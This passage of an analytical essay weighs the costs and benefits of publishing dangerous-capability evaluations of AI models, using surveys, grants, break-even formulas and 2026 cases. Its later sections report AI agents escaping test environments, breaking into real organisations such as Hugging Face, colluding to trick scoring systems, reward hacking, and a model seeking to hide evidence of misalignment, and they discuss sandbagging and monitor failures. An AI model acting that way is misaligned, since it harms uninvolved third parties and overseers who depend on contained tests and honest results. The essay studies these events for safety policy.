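METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The lack of robust figures also weakens the benefit side of Christiano's argument, because inaccurate information about capabilities does less to reduce risk. An investor can still act on the highest number.

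How badly his prediction failed depends on what counts as serious. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and the misconduct it saw was fairly open. But OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

The failure probably has something to do with how developers now train agents. Reinforcement learning with an automatic grader gives a model the kind of numerical goal that Christiano thought agents would avoid. Evaluation tasks suit this training well, so an evaluator who publishes them can no longer assume that faster progress in agents favours the safer kind.

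Part of his argument still holds. METR could read the model's written reasoning, and it praised OpenAI for not training the model to make that reasoning look acceptable, because such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Whether safety work grows as fast as the hype

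Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, made a different argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2025. She had once thought of safety research and AI capabilities as racing at independent speeds, so anything that sped up capabilities was bad. She came to think that public awareness of AI drives investment in both, so publishing a result can bring danger sooner and still leave the world better prepared for it.

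Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away and 100 people work on safety, so they will do 1,000 person-years of work before it arrives. Publishing a striking result brings the date forward by a year. If it attracts 50 more people to the work at once, they will all do 1,350 person-years in the nine years left. If it attracts only five, they will do 945, and publication has made matters worse. With these numbers, the result has to attract at least 12 people to be worth publishing.

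Barnes gives reasons to think the response is large. Many people began working on safety only after they saw ChatGPT or GPT-4. Governments act only when a capability is obvious. Researchers learn more from better models and can use them to automate some safety work, so she expects much of the safety work to happen shortly before a disaster would otherwise occur.

She also argues that computing power gets cheaper whatever evaluators do. In her extreme example, aliens are going to give humanity an unlimited supercomputer on a future date. It would be better to do some AI research beforehand, while computers are still weak enough to limit what can go wrong, than to start after the supercomputer arrives.

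METR is also tiny compared with the companies it tests. If its ten or so researchers were substantially speeding up multibillion-dollar projects, she says, it should be able to sell its evaluations for very large sums. She had the impression that the leading companies already knew roughly what METR had found. No METR release contained enough tasks to be worth training on directly, although a developer could use them to check whether its training was working.

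This is a good reply to the claim that METR's technical work speeds up the leading laboratories, but it doesn't answer the worry about investment. A small team can't do much of the industry's research, but it can influence how others invest. Even a company that already knows its own model's abilities learns something new when METR measures a competitor's model on the same scale. Barnes concedes that publication may encourage developers outside the top three to automate their research. She also takes seriously the possibility that companies irrationally underinvest in evaluations, in which case free ones would help them.

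She prefers to make concessions to such worries when it is easy to do so, without letting fear of harm stop the work. She thinks keeping quiet about what models can do is a poor safety strategy. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that anyone who put in the same effort as METR could quickly get the same performance out of the models.

Few critics of capability evaluations want companies to stop telling the public what their models can do. They object to tasks and graders that developers can use repeatedly as a target. This objection applies much less to a one-off report. Christiano's estimate covers both, along with some details of agent design, and the ratio of benefit to acceleration could be very different for each.

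### What 30 specialists thought in 2023

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to propose benchmarks for AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. It wanted to learn whether agents would soon replace people in large professions, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up AI research. Before funding any proposals, it acknowledged that the benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI but judged that the benefits were larger.

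Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, had first surveyed people in the field to find out whether most informed people would stop her. She was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If ten people can each take some risky action alone, the most optimistic may go ahead even though the other nine think it harmful.

Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI, and 30 of them (64%) replied. She asked whether the programme would be positive or negative overall, ignoring other uses of the money and time.

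| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The support was less enthusiastic than these totals suggest. When Cotra asked people for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. "Positive" meant only that a person was as confident as they ever were about disputed questions of AI strategy, so someone who rarely goes above 55% on such questions could choose it at 55%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who chose it, wrote that he was not confident the programme would do more good than harm, and thought there was about an even chance that Cotra had something better to do.

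Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "no idea". He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give a false sense of security or fail to measure the real problems, and he saw no workable plan for responding if they did reveal danger. He would have preferred to put effort into hard limits on AI capabilities, which he thought evaluations might help set and check.

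Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the money paid for. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training advanced language models on many game environments, and probably good to pay for fine-tuning runs that cost less than about $1 million. He also thought that slowing AI down is generally good, and was unconvinced by arguments that present-day humanity is better placed to handle very powerful AI.

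Cotra chose the sample herself. She looked for people with independent views and tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to Soares's institute, but everyone she chose already worked on AI risk. In her invitation, she said she thought the work would probably bring superhuman AI sooner but that the benefits would outweigh this. The recipients were also replying to a major funder of their field.

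She disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and she barred his organisation's evaluation team, ARC Evals, from applying. Christiano, the best-known advocate of sharing this information, gave one of the 30 replies and was among the 17 respondents who agreed to be named.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a narrow majority, with 18 against and 4 with no idea. Asking different people could have changed the result much more. Thirty people who share colleagues and read the same arguments also provide less evidence than 30 independent judgements would.

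The survey asked about measuring the general abilities of AI systems, not about dangerous-capability evaluations. One respondent, Jonathan Uesato, was even more confident about those evaluations because they focus more on safety and contribute less directly to general progress. His view is more plausible for tests of weapons knowledge than for tests of automated AI research, because developers badly want AI that can do such research.

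### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million in grants by July 2024, when it announced that the programme had closed. The programme's rules excluded projects that mainly aimed to design better agents, but allowed researchers to improve an agent incidentally while measuring how well current agents performed on a new benchmark. That exception is hard to avoid because a fair measurement needs a capable agent.

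That same month, defun (2024), a pseudonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum, complained in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that two of the programme's grants paid people who advance AI capabilities. One gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. The other gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office and software work. Its leader, Graham Neubig, was a co-founder of All Hands AI, which was developing OpenDevin, an open-source agent meant to complete software projects by itself.

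The two grants make up about 6% of the $25 million. Both paid for benchmarks, so the complaint doesn't show that the money went into building agents. But an expert who writes a test for agents learns how they fail and can use that knowledge to build their own. defun also quoted Max Nadeau, who worked on the programme, as expecting most of the effort to go into measurement and some into building an agent good enough to show what current models could do.

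Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on extreme risks, replied that a funder can reasonably support the useful part of a person's work even if other parts are harmful. Benchmarks suit this arrangement because the funder can tell whether the recipient has produced a good one. He thought a new benchmark would mostly replace other, equally good targets for developers, while giving the public information it would otherwise lack. He expected that giving developers a target would become more dangerous as AI approached major impacts. He was mildly sceptical of these particular grants because projects of this kind often turn out to be underwhelming.

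In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy focused on abilities relevant to global catastrophe. It preferred tests of cyberattacks to tests of general coding, and most preferred tests of the steps that hold attackers back. It also asked researchers to keep a representative test set private when they published a benchmark. These changes would exclude some of the general work that worried defun, but automated AI research remained one of Open Philanthropy's main interests. Under the earlier programme, it had already paid Princeton $863,143 for a benchmark of that ability.

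By then, Open Philanthropy could point to a practical benefit of its funding. The British and American AI safety institutes had used several benchmarks in pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the funder cited Cybench as one example from its earlier programme. Amazon researchers later used Cybench to evaluate hacking agents they had trained.

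## Whether the value holds when alignment is easy and when it is hard

A benchmark that government institutes run before a model's release does some good only if the result can lead someone to act differently. If everyone ignores the result, nothing offsets the acceleration and the disclosed hazards. The claim that these evaluations do more good than harm whether alignment proves easy or hard therefore depends on how often results change decisions. A short formula shows how much:

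$$V = rB - A - H$$

$B$ is the benefit if a result changes a decision for the better, and $r$ is the chance that it does. (In Christiano's calculation, $r$ stood for days returned, but here it is a probability.) $A$ is the cost of acceleration, $H$ is the harm from disclosure and from the testing itself, and $V$ is the net value. The evaluation breaks even when

$$r^* = \frac{A+H}{B}$$

If a changed decision would be worth 100 and each evaluation costs 5, one evaluation in 20 has to change a decision to break even. A decision counts only if it would have gone differently without the evaluation. If the yeast developer's lawyers had already insisted on safeguards, the score of 55% did not change the decision.

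Withholding a result lowers $A$ and $H$, but it can also lower $r$, because a finding that only the developer sees can't persuade a regulator or a customer.

### Two cases with invented numbers

If alignment is easy, the main reason to measure dangerous capabilities is to guard against deliberate misuse. The decisions at stake are fairly easy to carry out, such as adding a filter, checking who the customers are, or keeping a model's weights private. Acceleration does little harm because the systems that arrive early are controllable, and people also get useful ones sooner. If $B$ is 100, $A$ is 1 and $H$ is 4 on an arbitrary scale, the break-even chance is 5%.

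If alignment is hard, a timely warning could prevent an unintended catastrophe, so $B$ is much larger. But researchers also need time to solve the problem, and acceleration leaves them less of it. If, for example, $B$ is 1,000, $A$ is 200 and $H$ is 10, the break-even chance rises to 21%.

| Chance that a result changes a decision ($r$) | Net value if alignment is easy | Net value if alignment is hard |
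|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3 | −190 |
| 5% | 0 | −160 |
| 10% | 5 | −110 |
| 21% | 16 | 0 |
| 30% | 25 | 90 |

With these numbers, evaluation is worth doing in both cases only if $r$ is above 21%. If $r$ is between 5% and 21%, evaluation helps when alignment is easy and does damage when it is hard. Someone unsure which case is real might require only that the average be positive. At an $r$ of 10%, it is positive only if the chance that alignment is hard is below about 4%.

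The result depends heavily on the figure of 200 for acceleration. If the figure is 20 instead, the hard case breaks even at 3%, which is lower than in the easy case. Christiano guesses that the benefits of sharing information are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, so he would probably prefer a figure nearer to 20. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether the claim is robust, because they disagree about how much acceleration a published evaluation causes and how much it matters.

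### Detection and action

The table assumes that $r$ is the same in both cases, which is unlikely. A result changes a decision only if the test detects the danger and someone then acts on it. If $d$ is the chance of detection and $a$ is the chance of action once the danger is known, then

$$r = d \times a$$

Barnett and Thiergart give reasons to expect $d$ to be lower when alignment is hard. To assess misuse, evaluators only need to find the abilities that human attackers could find. But a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no person has drawn out of it. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Fine-tuning can counter sandbagging where people have examples of good performance to train on, but they have no such examples for attacks that no human has thought of.

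Testing a finished model may also come too late. A developer worried about misuse can still decide not to release the model, but if the model itself is the danger, training it and using it inside the company may already be unsafe. Developers hope to see milder warning signs in earlier models, but Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can be sure that these will come first.

The chance of action probably falls as well, because the company has more to lose. A filter annoys some customers, but abandoning a model could cost the company billions of dollars and push it out of the market. If tests detect the danger half the time in the hard case, someone would have to act on 42% of the warnings for the combined chance of detection and action to reach 21%.

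A test can also change a decision for the worse. If a company drops a precaution because of a misleadingly low score, the loss belongs on the cost side of the formula. If this happens in 5% of evaluations in the hard case and causes a loss of 1,000 each time, the expected loss is 50, which raises the break-even chance from 21% to 26%. Soares, who answered "no idea" in Cotra's survey, was worried about this kind of false security. Even an accurate statement that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may lead a politician to worry too little about the next model.

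### Whether evaluations need rules that do not exist

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) think $r$ is close to zero. They argue that an evaluation matters only if somebody forbids companies to build or deploy systems that turn out to be dangerous, and that no law does this. They say that no company has ever had to block, delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. In their view, evaluation is worse than useless because it uses money and talented people that could go to campaigning for such a law.

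The campaigners also object to where evaluations place the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but disagree about almost everything else, including how likely this is. The campaigners conclude that companies should have to prove their research safe before continuing, whereas evaluators let them continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. The companies also decide which evaluators get access, when, and under what confidentiality terms, so an evaluator who speaks out risks losing the work.

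Defenders of evaluation respond by pointing to AI laws passed in the European Union, California, New York, Texas and South Korea, some of which they say evaluators helped bring about. More such laws will be easier to pass if working tests are available, because a legislature then only has to make a voluntary practice compulsory. Where no law applies, companies may do as they like, so the burden of proof falls on the public whether or not anyone runs evaluations.

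The defenders compare this with medicine. American companies once sold drugs with very little regulation. Since 1962 they have had to prove that a drug works before selling it. The law that required this built on decades of weaker rules and followed a public outcry over a disaster. On this view, $r$ can stay low for years and then jump if evaluators have the tests ready.

This argument is good if alignment is easy, because a society can recover from a misuse disaster and then tighten its rules. It is weaker if alignment is hard, since the first disaster might leave nobody able to regulate. Existing laws don't fully answer the campaigners either. The publishing duties in California's SB 53, for instance, let people see test results but fall far short of forbidding a release.

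The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer. A high score is much stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, so capability tests suit a rule that lets companies proceed until someone finds a danger. A rule that required proof of safety would need other evidence, and Barnett and Thiergart think nobody yet knows how to produce it for a misaligned system.

### How ignored results weaken later ones

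An evaluation can also affect how people respond to the next one. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht argues that people learn to do nothing about alarming results when those results have no consequences. Companies were releasing models alongside worrying scores, and no country required a model to meet a particular standard before release. If such models cause no visible harm, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators raised false alarms.

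Suppose $r$ starts at 25% and each ignored result reduces it by a tenth. After two ignored results, $r$ is about 20%, already below the break-even point of 21% in the hard case. In the easy case, $r$ takes 16 ignored results to fall below 5%.

Leicht also points out that people interpret the same finding in opposite ways. If a model deceives its testers after they told it to pursue a goal at any cost, people who were already worried see a dangerous ability, while others see a model following instructions. This makes agreement on a legal threshold unlikely. Developers may even benefit from a frightening result, since it suggests their product is powerful.

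He suggests that each evaluation should lead to a recommendation, from "don't release this" to "release it without limits", and should state whether the concern is about this model or later ones. Evaluators may be reluctant to make recommendations, because that requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable as well as a measurement. But without a recommendation, it is hard to tell afterwards whether a company ignored a warning or never received one.

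### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a capability result changing a decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework requires.

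OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical classification on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a private version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version too. The remaining evidence came from expert-led tests against a well-protected browser and operating system.

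OpenAI then restricted Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Two days later, it released the model broadly with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced. The result changed the timing and terms of the release but did not prevent it.

This counts against the view that evaluations never change anything. It doesn't contradict the campaigners' narrower point about outside evaluators, because OpenAI ran the assessment itself and applied its own rule. The restrictions may also have cost the company less than they seem to. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue, so giving selected partners special access also fits its commercial plans.

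Only part of that summer's slowdown was due to the capability result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to both the preliminary findings on Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the incident. The tighter controls specific to Astra, such as monitoring whenever the model uses tools, are better evidence about $r$ than the slowdown.

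### A pledge withdrawn

A company can repeal rules it set for itself. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI accepted some weeks of delay and restricted some features. Anthropic withdrew a promise to make a much larger sacrifice, under competitive conditions in which keeping it would hurt the company most. Together, the two cases suggest that $r$ is substantial for modest precautions and low for stopping altogether. Modest precautions may be enough if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, only a company or government willing to stop may be able to obtain the benefit of 1,000 in the invented example.

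Despite the withdrawn pledge, Anthropic does still respond to evidence. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several occasions when it interrupted its work. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, such as writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

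| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main evidence behind it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of training | The model was gaming its rewards | Alignment |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Models could cheat in some of them, and some runs had mistakenly trained on the model's reasoning | Alignment and engineering |
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | Models had reached real organisations during tests | Accidents |
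| August | OpenAI tightens controls on Astra | Preliminary cyber results | Capability |
| September | OpenAI restricts Astra's advanced cyber features | Confirmed cyber results | Capability |

Only the last two rows are evidence that dangerous-capability evaluations change decisions. But the companies chose which decisions to describe, and a company is less likely to report a warning it disregarded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives an example of unheeded warnings. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

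### What a capability result leaves open

*Path to Astra* reports results from both alignment and capability tests. According to OpenAI, Astra is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol in the wrong hands but better behaved.

The evidence of better behaviour comes partly from honeypots, tests that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

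That is a large improvement, but observing no attempts does not show that the true rate is zero. A model that misbehaved in 3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of making no attempts in 100 independent tests. With 1,200 agents running at once, that rate would mean about 36 misbehaving. Barnett and Thiergart add that a honeypot can reveal misalignment but can never robustly demonstrate alignment, because a sophisticated model may recognise the trap.

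If alignment is easy, a developer whose model scores high on capability and does well on alignment tests can reasonably conclude that it mainly has to guard against human misuse. If alignment is hard, the good alignment results are the results most likely to be wrong. The capability score then matters more, because it shows how much damage the model could do if it were misaligned. But if the developer responds to a capability test by strengthening its filters against malicious users, those filters do little about a model that acts on its own.

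### Harm done while tests run

Some of the harm $H$ occurs before there is anything to publish, so no publication rule can reduce it. Evaluators have to switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure the most it can do in cybersecurity. In 2026, several models without those safeguards reached real organisations.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the most serious case on 21 July. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to the test. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents were involved, and that agents had worked together for days to trick the scoring system (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had asked the two groups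 to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. The instructions told the models that the test environments had no internet connection, but the outside partner that built the environments had left them connected by mistake.

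Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs under the same conditions would produce about four more intrusions. The estimate is rough, partly because four of the six runs came from one scenario, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Even so, an event that is very unlikely in any one run can become likely over a whole testing programme.

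Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In a later assessment, it added a fourth incident, from January, and took a harsher view. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5's attempt with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

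The accidents were therefore informative. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Both companies changed more of their work in response to accidents than OpenAI did in response to Astra's scores. But the organisations the models broke into had not agreed to join an experiment, and counting what the accidents taught as a benefit of evaluation would reward evaluators for losing control of their tests.

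### How the companies changed their testing

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, then resumed them with a program that blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices. Testers should use environments with no internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, so that they can find the gaps. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.

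Instructions to the model now have to state which systems it may access. Anthropic recommends telling a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. If a model is told there is no internet and that turns out to be false, as it did in these incidents, the model may start to doubt that anything it sees is real.

OpenAI separated its test environments more thoroughly from the internet and its other systems, and expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

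These measures reduce $H$, but they also make evaluation slower and more expensive, which will matter more to a small nonprofit than to OpenAI. They can also make it less accurate, because a real attacker has internet access and a model tested without it may seem less capable than it is. Anthropic allows exceptions if the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

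When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Other monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's explanation.

Tests without tools carry almost none of this risk, because a model answering multiple-choice questions about virology can't break into anything. Tests of hacking or automated AI research have to let the model act. Better isolation and clearer instructions should remove most of the danger if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, the models most worth testing are also the most likely to resist containment. In the invented hard case, raising $H$ from 10 to 60 raises the break-even chance from 21% to 26%, even if the evaluators publish nothing.
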